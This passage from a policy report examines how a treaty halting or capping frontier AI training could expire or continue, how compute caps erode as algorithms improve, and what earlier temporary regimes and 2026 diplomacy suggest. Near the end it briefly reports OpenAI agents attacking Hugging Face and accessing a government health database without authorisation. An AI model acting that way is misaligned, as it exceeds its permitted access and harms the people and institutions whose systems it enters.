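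The August pause also shows the limits of a short fixed term, because OpenAI needed another pause about a month later. A longer first pause might not have prevented this, but the end of the two weeks did not mean that the company had solved its problems.

### If the talks fail

The most important part of a sunset clause is whether the rules lapse or continue if members reach the deadline without an agreement. Any member that prefers the outcome the treaty specifies can get it by making sure the talks fail.

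If the agreement lapsed, this would favour whoever could train the largest model the next day. Since most AI compute is in the United States, US negotiators could ask for large concessions in exchange for renewing the agreement. A lapse would also favour any state that had secretly prepared for it.

Continuing the arrangement by default favours whichever country would lose the race that would follow if it ended. Scher and colleagues accept that their halt would give up the American lead in AI, so after a few years the United States might gain most from ending it and China from keeping it. But if China built up its own chip industry during the halt, a lapse might come to suit it better. Governments would be choosing the default years before they knew whom it would favour, which might make a fair rule easier to agree on at the start than later.

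New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, shows what can happen when an agreement lapses. It limited deployed nuclear warheads to 1,550, and the two countries extended it in 2021. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) describes how its expiration in February 2026 opened the way to a possible new arms race. Restraint can continue without a binding treaty, though. According to Just Security, the United States and the Soviet Union largely observed the limits of the SALT II treaty until 1986, although it never entered into force.

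Governments should not count on such restraint for AI. Building missiles takes years, and rivals can often watch it happen. The largest data centre of late 2026 could finish a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in less than nine days, so a state relying on a rival's informal restraint might have about a week to detect that the rival had started one.

MacAskill's draft sets a deadline but no default if the deadline passes without agreement. If definitive arrangements count as an amendment to the treaty, they need two thirds of the votes. The United States could block them with its 52%, as could the other members together if they held the remaining 48%, so a deadlock is quite possible.

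If the interim treaty continued past the fixed date, the United States would keep its majority on ordinary decisions and would have little reason to accept a successor that gave it less. If the treaty lapsed, the ban on frontier training outside the project would end too, while half of the project's computing power would still be on American territory. The smaller founders would be in a weak position either way. Their best chance to settle which of these happens by default is before they join, while the United States still wants their money, their researchers and their part of the chip supply chain.

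### How a fixed cap erodes

Even if the rules continue unchanged, a compute cap weakens as methods improve. If methods become g times more efficient every year, a cap has to fall by a factor of gᵗ over t years to hold capability constant:

cap after t years = original cap ÷ gᵗ

Scher and colleagues take g to be 3, a figure from a 2024 paper by Ho and others on past progress in language models. At that rate, a cap would have to fall 243-fold in five years and about 59,000-fold in ten. MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would drop to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, below the level at which its agreement starts to require approval for a run.

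Developers could train more and more capable models under the ceiling if it never changed. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a run within the ceiling could match GPT-4's training run in less than three years, and a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over five.

The true value of g is uncertain, and small differences in it matter a great deal over a decade, so the table shows results for several values. Only the figure of 3 comes from Scher and colleagues, and the others are for comparison. The last column shows how long it would take before a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval under MIRI's agreement, could achieve what takes 10²⁴ FLOP at the start.

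| Yearly gain (g) | Required cut after 5 years | Required cut after 10 years | Years until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8-fold | 58-fold | 11.4 |
| 2 | 32-fold | 1,024-fold | 6.6 |
| 3 | 243-fold | 59,049-fold | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3,125-fold | 9.8 million-fold | 2.9 |

An average also hides sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors would have plenty of warning that a cap was failing if gains were steady, but they might have very little after an invention like this. MacAskill thinks that if an intelligence explosion is a real possibility, efficiency might improve by a factor of 100,000 within a year. A single H100 chip running at 40% of its peak could then complete in about seven hours a training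 run that would have needed 10²⁴ operations a year earlier.

MIRI's 16-chip rule weakens in the same way. At a g of 3, one H100 could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. If the trend continued long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

This is their main reason for restricting research as well as training. There is good reason to expect a halt to lower g. The research restrictions would leave fewer people looking for better methods, and the cap on training might also slow research by itself, because some improvements appear only in large runs.

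One commenter in the AI Futures Project's online discussion estimates that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that were right, and a halt prevented all of that scale-dependent progress, the cap would erode only about threefold in ten years, as much as it does now in one. Nobody has tested this, and the halt would still allow experiments of up to 10²⁴ FLOP, so threefold is optimistic.

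Others in the same discussion disagree about how much the research limits matter. The commenter who fears that open research will produce superhuman AI on modest hardware doubts that limits on compute would be enough on their own. Another would let algorithms keep improving but heavily restrict the supply of chips, and thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Their disagreement is about g, which would have to fall a long way when chips are scarce for the second view to hold. At a g of 3, a fixed stock of chips would after 15 years do the work of a stock 14 million times larger.

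Under MIRI's agreement, the Technical Body could test models trained under the declared limits to learn what developers can now achieve with a given amount of compute, and use the results to decide whether the limits should change. It would also watch for new ways of getting more out of old models, such as better prompts. Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue despite the research ban, so they treat the numbers in their draft as a starting point.

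### Combining a date with a test

A treaty could require a review on the fixed date instead of ending the rules. Outside experts would report on whether developers had met the readiness criteria. Unless a supermajority of members found that developers had met them, the rules would continue and members would schedule another review for a few years later. Members would still have a scheduled decision to make, but there would be no preset date on which everyone became free to race.

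Continuing the restrictions by default also gives power to a minority. Suppose a council of 15 states, like the one in the companion to MIRI's draft, needs ten votes to end the restrictions. Any six members could then keep them in force indefinitely. If the restrictions instead lapsed unless ten members renewed them, any six could end them. The choice depends on which mistake is worse. Governments could correct an unnecessary extension at the next review, though people would have gone without useful technology in the meantime. They might never be able to correct a decision that let someone build an uncontrolled superintelligence. That is a strong argument for continuing limits on training by default.

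The argument is weaker for some of an interim body's powers. The treaty could let the training limits continue but have emergency powers lapse unless a fresh vote keeps them in force, as the Director-General's emergency changes do under MIRI's draft. The limits on research are a harder case. They are among the most intrusive parts of the agreement, which is a good reason to make governments justify them regularly, but the cap would erode faster if they lapsed.

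The treaty could require fewer votes to end the regime at each review, so that a small group could not prolong it forever. Ending it might take 12 of the council's 15 votes at the first review, ten at the second and eight at the third. This would reassure governments that fear a permanent halt, but it would also encourage those that wanted to resume training to stop cooperating on safety and wait for the third review. The threshold could not be lowered this way on MIRI's Council, which has only two members, because any supermajority would require both.

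Another option is a series of short extensions. An article in The Bulwark argues that in 2021 the Biden administration should have sought a shorter extension of New START, with further extensions that depended on good-faith negotiations with Russia and brought China into the process. Applied to AI, each extension might depend on whether members had admitted inspectors and funded the safety research they promised. This would keep up the pressure to negotiate. But members would never be more than a year or two from a possible lapse, when the temptation to cheat is greatest. A state that wanted the agreement to end could also accuse the others of bad faith.

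The cap needs its own timetable, whatever the rule for ending the regime. At a g of 3, a cap left unchanged for the three years between MIRI's conferences would allow 27 times as much effective compute by the end of that period. The Technical Body could adjust the cap sooner, but the Council could veto the change, and without a change the limit would keep weakening. A treaty could instead lower the cap every year in line with measured progress unless the Council voted to stop the reduction.

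Governments might prefer a cap that rises a little each day on a published schedule, so that no single date brings a large jump in capability. They would have to account for better training methods when setting the schedule. If the cap rose tenfold over five years while methods became three times as efficient each year, developers could do the equivalent of 2,430 times as much training at the end as at the start.

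## What became of earlier temporary regimes?

Governments have set up temporary regimes before, some with an end date and others with conditions to meet before they could end. The six cases here range from a plan to control the atomic bomb to American stewardship of internet names. They are too few to show how such regimes usually end, but they show what happened when governments had to apply the dates and conditions they had written.

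### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if other countries accepted international control of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented it on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan in a speech on 14 June. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech.

An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, including the production of bomb material, and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch thought this would make inspection easier, because if only the Authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, one run by anyone else would be an obvious sign of cheating. Proposals for a single international AI project rely on the same logic.

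The United States would keep its bombs during a transition with three main steps:

1. Countries agree on a system of control and on penalties for violations.
2. The system goes into effective operation.
3. The United States stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and shares its knowledge of how to make them with the Authority.

President Truman refused to give up American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. But Baruch did not say who would decide that the control system was effective, and American officials were not firmly committed to the last step. In US State Department notes of a delegation meeting, Admiral Turner worried that the public thought the United States had already agreed to destroy its bombs once the Authority was working. He wanted the Joint Chiefs of Staff to give their opinion before anyone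 made a definite commitment.

The order of steps favoured the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the process would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, so the United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the plan with its bombs intact. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the state of its research and the size of its uranium and thorium deposits, and the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

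The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. In the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), he was still arguing that international control made no sense until countries had agreed on prohibition. His order would have removed the American bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. An American chronology in ICAAD's collection of nuclear documents records that by January 1952, when both countries had the bomb, the Soviet Union was proposing that prohibition and control take effect at the same time.

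The two sides also disagreed about punishment. Baruch wanted to remove the Security Council veto in atomic matters, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might be able to build a bomb within a year. Critics such as Wallace replied that the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, including by going to war.

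At the end of December 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains. The world's stock of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

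The order of steps gave each side a good reason to refuse the plan, but both might have refused it even if the order had been fairer. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. One was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their country's survival.

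### Intelsat's promise to renegotiate

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill models his AGI project, began in 1964 under an explicitly temporary agreement. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the full text. Members owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to their contributions towards an estimated cost of $200 million. Comsat, a private American company created under a 1962 law, held 61% and managed the system. Britain had the next largest share, at 8.4%.

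Each member's votes were proportional to its share. Later members could take up to 17% in total, reducing everyone else's share proportionally. The American share could therefore never fall below about 50.6% (61% × 0.83), so no majority could form without the United States. On 14 kinds of major decision, the United States also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. For some of the more urgent decisions, this threshold fell to 8.5% if the members could not agree within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*.

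In return for these terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. The 1964 agreement set a timetable:

- Intelsat's governing committee would report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 at the latest.
- The United States would convene a conference within three months of the report.
- Members would aim to have the permanent arrangements in force by 1 January 1970.

If members missed the final deadline, the interim terms would stay in force until they agreed on new ones. This default suited the United States, which could have kept its majority by dragging out the talks.

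The committee reported in December 1968 and the conference opened in February 1969, but members did not agree on the text until May 1971, after Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. The agreement took effect in February 1973, about three years behind schedule.

Even so, the United States gave up its dominant position. The new terms capped its vote at 40%, however much it used the system, and Intelsat took over management from Comsat during a transition that lasted until 1979. The permanent treaty (DIPublico, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)*, 1971) also created an assembly in which each state had one vote and major decisions required a two-thirds majority.

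American officials had expected the permanent terms to be less favourable and had accepted this so that they could start quickly. They also wanted the network to win support abroad during the Cold War, and holding on to a temporary majority would have undermined that aim. Other members had some leverage too, since any of them could leave with three months' notice and the network needed ground stations in their countries.

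Smaller members of an AGI project might not have the same leverage. A satellite network is of little use without other countries to connect to, but a country that controlled AGI might need its partners less each year.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's first term

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years. It allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons for the time being, provided they pursued disarmament talks in good faith. The other members agreed not to acquire any. The first American and Soviet drafts had no time limit, but Italy, West Germany and others did not want to renounce nuclear weapons for ever while their neighbours kept them.

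Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required members to meet after 25 years and decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. It did not make the extension depend on whether the five nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament.

When members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in 1995, a group that included Indonesia proposed extending it for rolling terms of 25 years. This would have given states without nuclear weapons regular opportunities to press for disarmament. But most members supported an indefinite extension, and the conference adopted it on 11 May without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers accepted stronger reviews of the treaty and goals that included a ban on nuclear tests. The conference also called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

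Negotiators completed the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's fixed term had given the non-nuclear states a bargaining advantage, which they used once, mostly in exchange for promises. Members of an interim AI regime would give up a similar advantage if they agreed to make it permanent before the leading powers had done what they promised. The rolling terms that Indonesia's group wanted would have preserved the non-nuclear states' advantage but repeatedly put the Non-Proliferation Treaty's future in doubt.

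### Kosovo's standards

After NATO's bombing campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, the United Nations took over the government of Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. Security Council Resolution 1244 set up the mission for an initial 12 months, to continue after that unless the Council decided otherwise. The resolution left Kosovo's final status open.

In 2002 Michael Steiner, the head of the UN mission in Kosovo, announced a policy of "standards before status". Kosovo's institutions would have to meet eight standards before talks could begin on whether Kosovo should become independent. These included the rule of law, freedom of movement and the safe return of people who had fled.

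Riots in Kosovo in March 2004 killed 19 people and showed that delaying talks on its final status was dangerous too. The UN then asked a Norwegian diplomat, Kai Eide, to review the situation. In 2005 he found that progress was uneven, and especially poor for Serbs and other minorities. He still recommended starting the talks, because he didn't think there would ever be a good moment for them. The Security Council agreed that October.

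The talks produced a plan for independence under international supervision, but Serbia rejected it and Russia opposed it in the Council. Kosovo declared independence in 2008 without the Council's approval. The UN mission had an initial term of one year, but ending it required a decision that the Council's permanent members could not agree on, so it still existed 25 years later.

In Kosovo, the people judging the standards relaxed them when delay began to look more dangerous than going ahead with talks. An AI regime could come under similar pressure if its members feared a secret project or the agreement's collapse. One defense of Eide's decision is that Kosovo's institutions might keep improving during and after the talks. That defense would not work for a handoff to AI systems, because people might not be able to correct the systems' goals afterwards.

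### The Iran deal's date and finding

In the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Some limits were to last 10 years and others 15 or more.

Several further steps would fall due on "Transition Day", when the European Union was to end more of its sanctions and Iran was to seek ratification of stricter inspection rules. That day would come in October 2023, eight years after the agreement's formal adoption, or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. The steps would fall due at eight years even if the IAEA never reached that conclusion.

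The agreement also had an unusual penalty for violations, known as "snapback". If a party reported serious non-compliance to the Security Council, earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran. The power to trigger snapback would expire in October 2025.

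The agreement broke down well before these dates. The United States withdrew in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran started exceeding them in 2019 and later enriched uranium to 60%, when the agreed maximum was 3.67%. The IAEA never reached the finding that would have brought Transition Day forward. When the day arrived in 2023, UN restrictions on Iran's missiles lapsed, but the European Union and Britain kept sanctions they were due to lift.

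Britain, France and Germany used the snapback power in August 2025, about seven weeks before it expired. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. UN sanctions returned in September, though Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. Iran declared the agreement over in October. Because of the expiry date, the Europeans had to either act or lose their strongest means of pressure.

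### The internet's naming functions

For years, the US Commerce Department oversaw the central records that direct internet traffic for endings such as .com and .uk. ICANN, a California nonprofit, maintained the records under a contract with the department. In a 1998 policy paper, the department planned to end its oversight by September 2000, but it continued past that date.

In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up its oversight role if ICANN and the internet community produced a plan that met its published conditions. The plan had to have broad support, protect the system's security and stability, meet the needs of its users, and keep the internet open. The department would not accept a plan that put governments or an intergovernmental body in charge.

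The contract was due to expire in September 2015, but the department extended it for a year because the plan was not ready. ICANN submitted the plan in March 2016, and the department concluded in June that it met the conditions. Four American states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract lapsed at the end of September. ICANN kept the work and accepted new rules that let its community remove directors and reject budgets.

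This transfer was the most orderly of the six, partly because it was one of the easiest. ICANN had been doing the work for years, so the department already knew how competent it was and could judge its new rules by reading them. The department's own role had become largely clerical. The department also wanted to leave, which made it more willing to judge ICANN ready than an AI custodian might be to judge its successor.

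### What carries over to AI compute

| Case | Date, criterion or both | Who judged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Criterion: effective international control | Nobody named | Never adopted |
| Intelsat | Date for a report and talks | Member governments | Permanent organisation about three years late |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Date: 25 years | Majority of members | Indefinite extension |
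| Kosovo | Criterion: eight standards | UN officials and the Security Council | Talks opened with the standards partly met; no agreed settlement |
| Iran deal | Both, whichever came first | IAEA, for the finding | Collapse after the American withdrawal; UN sanctions returned |
| Internet naming | Both: published conditions and a contract date | US Commerce Department | Transfer to ICANN after a one-year extension |

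The United States gave up control broadly as promised in two cases, Intelsat and internet naming. In both, it gained goodwill by leaving and lost little it needed for its security. A custodian of frontier compute would have much more to lose. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. The two transfers are therefore weak evidence that a state would give up control of the most capable AI systems.

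The lesson about the order of steps applies well here. Under both MIRI's halt and Plan A, the United States and China would declare their chips in the same period, which is fairer than Baruch's sequence. But declaring chips could be riskier for China. If it revealed where its smuggled chips were and how it had obtained them, the United States could leave the agreement and close the smuggling routes. The negotiators could reduce this risk by pairing each Chinese disclosure with an American concession that would be hard to reverse.

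Intelsat's interim terms set firm dates for talks and continued until they were replaced. That is a better model for limits on AI training than the Iran deal's rule, which would lift the limits on a set date with or without evidence of safety. Requiring both the date and the evidence would avoid that, but could leave the regime in place indefinitely, like the UN mission in Kosovo.

However, frontier AI may advance too quickly for delays like Intelsat's. If frontier training compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow 64-fold in three years. Enforcement would also have to be faster, because the largest data centres could finish a frontier training run well within the periods that concerned earlier regimes. Baruch worried about a state that could build a bomb within a year of seizing a plant, and the Iran deal's snapback took 30 days.

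Private ownership is another important difference. States controlled the nuclear facilities in Baruch's day, so they could promise to hand them over. Intelsat is a closer comparison because a private company held the American share, and the interim agreement required any permanent terms to protect members' investments. An AI treaty that put chips into custody would probably need a similar guarantee covering far larger sums. Intelsat's $200 million would be about $2 billion today, a sixteenth of the estimated cost of the Stargate Abilene data centre alone.

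Comsat was also easier for the government to direct than today's AI companies would be. It existed to carry out American satellite policy, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. AI companies built their data centres for their own purposes, so a government that promised to transfer control of those centres would first need the legal power to do it.

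## Would governments and companies agree?

By December 2026, dozens of governments had endorsed some form of international oversight for frontier AI, but the United States and China had not agreed to limit training compute. Most AI compute is in those two countries, so an institution that other governments set up without them would have little frontier training to oversee.

### An institution to "explore"

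On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It had 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

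Such an institution would be far weaker than a custodian of compute. It could call a meeting, but the text gives it no power to stop a training run or hold chips. It would also act on what models can do rather than how much compute developers use, so it might learn that a model had crossed a threshold only after training ended. Nothing in the text suggests that it would be temporary.

The list of names is still a useful guide to who might join something stronger. Canada, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands signed, four of the nine countries MacAskill wants as founders of his AGI project. The Dutch signature matters most for compute, because the chip-equipment maker ASML is Dutch. The United Arab Emirates also signed, although Belfield had named it as a country that might resent chip controls. The published list did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or South Korea,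 though it remained open to other leaders.

French President Macron told a summit in Barbados in November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access. That would give countries without frontier developers some leverage, because developers want to sell to customers there.

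The UN and the government of Barbados hosted that summit in Bridgetown on 23 November. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight". At the closing press conference he asked them only to begin discussions on one, which is much easier to do.

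Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what Guterres would put in the framework:

- shared safety measures and common approaches to testing
- clear standards and basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for each country to put these into practice

In WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), the UN chief speaks of comparable assessments and common terminology that would let national systems work together. He does not want identical rules everywhere. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the summit's closing declaration as a political appeal without firm funding, and finds no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

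A year would be very fast for the UN. Berliner Zeitung points to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which governments extended to 2028 shortly before the summit. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to do the work.

### The American objection

The American government objects to any global institution for AI, whatever its powers. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). A year later France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Kratsios warned there that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General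 Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). In the same week President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme to control AI" (The Korea Times, *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump*, 2026). His government has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

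Trump has been more open to a deal with China alone. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). The next day he announced that the two would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for him, but notes that nobody has announced what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

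If the main American objection is to being governed by a world body, MIRI's halt has one advantage over the institution Norway and Finland want, because the United States would at first share control only with China. But the halt would also require American companies to stop frontier training, and Trump said in September that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

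Some American politicians disagree with him. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, VOA reports. Voters from both parties showed in that month's elections that they opposed unrestrained building of data centres, according to KJZZ. But critics of the sites complain about noise and pollution, so those results are weak evidence that voters would support a treaty on training.

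### What the United States and China are discussing

China confirmed in May 2026 that it would hold a formal dialogue on AI with the United States, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The two countries established it at a summit in Washington that September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one replaces "AI" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. American officials have since described two further subjects.

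| Subject | What officials have announced | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Risks and benefits of AI | The governments will exchange views | Written statements by both, September |
| AI incidents | A channel for communicating about them | Written statements by both, September |
| Testing | The United States expects to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release | Speech by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, November |
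| Military use | Humans should always be involved in military decisions | Television interview with Bessent, November |

None of this limits training compute, and the announcements do not require either country to declare its chips, admit inspectors or give notice of a large training run. The dialogue therefore does not include even the notification that MIRI suggests as an early step towards a halt.

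The incident channel is the most concrete part. Bessent says it would let either side promptly warn the other, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is unclear which incidents would qualify. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. He says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell the other side.

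A channel like this could prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack. It would do little to help oversee training, because a secret training run that went smoothly would not be an incident.

The military understanding is narrower than it first sounds. Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but in the same interview he described the agreement as covering the launch of any "major military operation". The second description would leave out most of what armed forces do with AI. The understanding would also be hard to check because nothing is in writing. According to Frudd, the American government had announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

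Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He still values the dialogue as a way to build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

### What the companies have offered

Frontier developers disagree about whether they should slow down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The news agency ANI, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, and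 that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

The first step is the only one a company can take without its competitors, and the only one anyone promised to take. Evaluators on site could give early warning of a dangerous run, but only the other two steps could provide the power to stop it.

Anthropic's policy shows why the second step is hard. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The best argument for the change is that a company that pauses while others catch up gives its place to developers who may be less careful. Every company that is not clearly ahead can make the same argument, so voluntary pauses are least likely when the race is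 close.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, favoured continued investment and rapid development, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Zuckerberg has a reasonable case. In September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reports in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's two pauses in training also show that a company can stop by itself after something goes wrong. Such restraint works only if companies recognise the danger in time and are willing to accept the disadvantage of acting alone. Meta is also divided, since Alexandr Wang urged researchers in a November essay to depart from the "default path".

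Nvidia has more to lose from a halt than most companies because it sells the chips. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, had pushed to keep access to the Chinese market and was close to Trump. He resigned on 12 November, and The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) suggests that his departure could have far-reaching effects on American chip export policy.

Companies that want to slow down and companies that want to press ahead did sign one document, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in the accord on 29 September. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Brussels Times describes it as focused mainly on self-regulation. The accord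 is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Both groups could accept it because it does not require them to slow down or press ahead.

The accord could still help a later treaty if the auditors learned to check security and training records. Governments could then draw on trained people and some agreed methods. But a company could satisfy its auditor while training a model of any size.

### Why being ahead makes agreement harder

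The country in the lead gives up the most by joining a compute agreement early. Trump told reporters in September that the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". He said he did not want to open American AI to China, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up". Bessent says that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American companies to stay at the frontier. If the American government stopped training and then discovered that China had not, it would have lost both its lead and its best defence.

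This is the strongest argument for refusing a halt that nobody can verify. It is a weaker argument for refusing every agreement, because American systems have also caused serious incidents that staying ahead of China would not have prevented. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

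A lead would also let the United States slow down at an acceptable risk, though Trump treats it as a reason not to. MIRI's drafters estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States stopped. If Trump's figure is right, the United States could stop for twice that long or more before losing its place.

China, by contrast, worries that a treaty that stops everyone where they are could keep it in second place. MIRI's halt, for example, would leave the United States with about seven times as much compute as China, which would put it far ahead if the halt collapsed. China would also have to trust a rival that is trying to hold it back in other ways. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according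 to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Xi has asked China and the United States to draw on their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other. He also says that AI must remain "always under human control", so China could support safety rules while rejecting a limit that preserved the American lead. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators agree that more American restrictions would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

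If they are right, the main thing the United States could offer China is losing value. Belfield suggested relaxing export controls in return for compliance, but Bessent says Chinese companies have placed few orders even for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence. He thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips, so the offer would still be worth something. But if China expects to make its own, it has less reason to accept inspections in return for foreign ones.

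McGuire describes the resulting problem: the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the winner of the race gets a prize worth 1 and the loser gets nothing. The United States thinks it will win with probability p, and China thinks that it will win with probability q. Both think there is a chance c that the race ends in a catastrophe, which leaves neither with anything. Racing is then worth p(1 − c) to the United States and q(1 − c) to China. If an agreement would avoid the catastrophe and let them divide the whole prize, they can find a division that suits both only if:

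(p + q)(1 − c) ≤ 1

When the two governments agree on the odds, p and q add up to 1, and any risk of catastrophe makes a deal possible. When both are optimistic, p and q add up to more than 1, and the risk has to be larger before a deal is possible.

| American estimate of its own chances | Chinese estimate of its own chances | Smallest risk of catastrophe that allows a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | Any risk |
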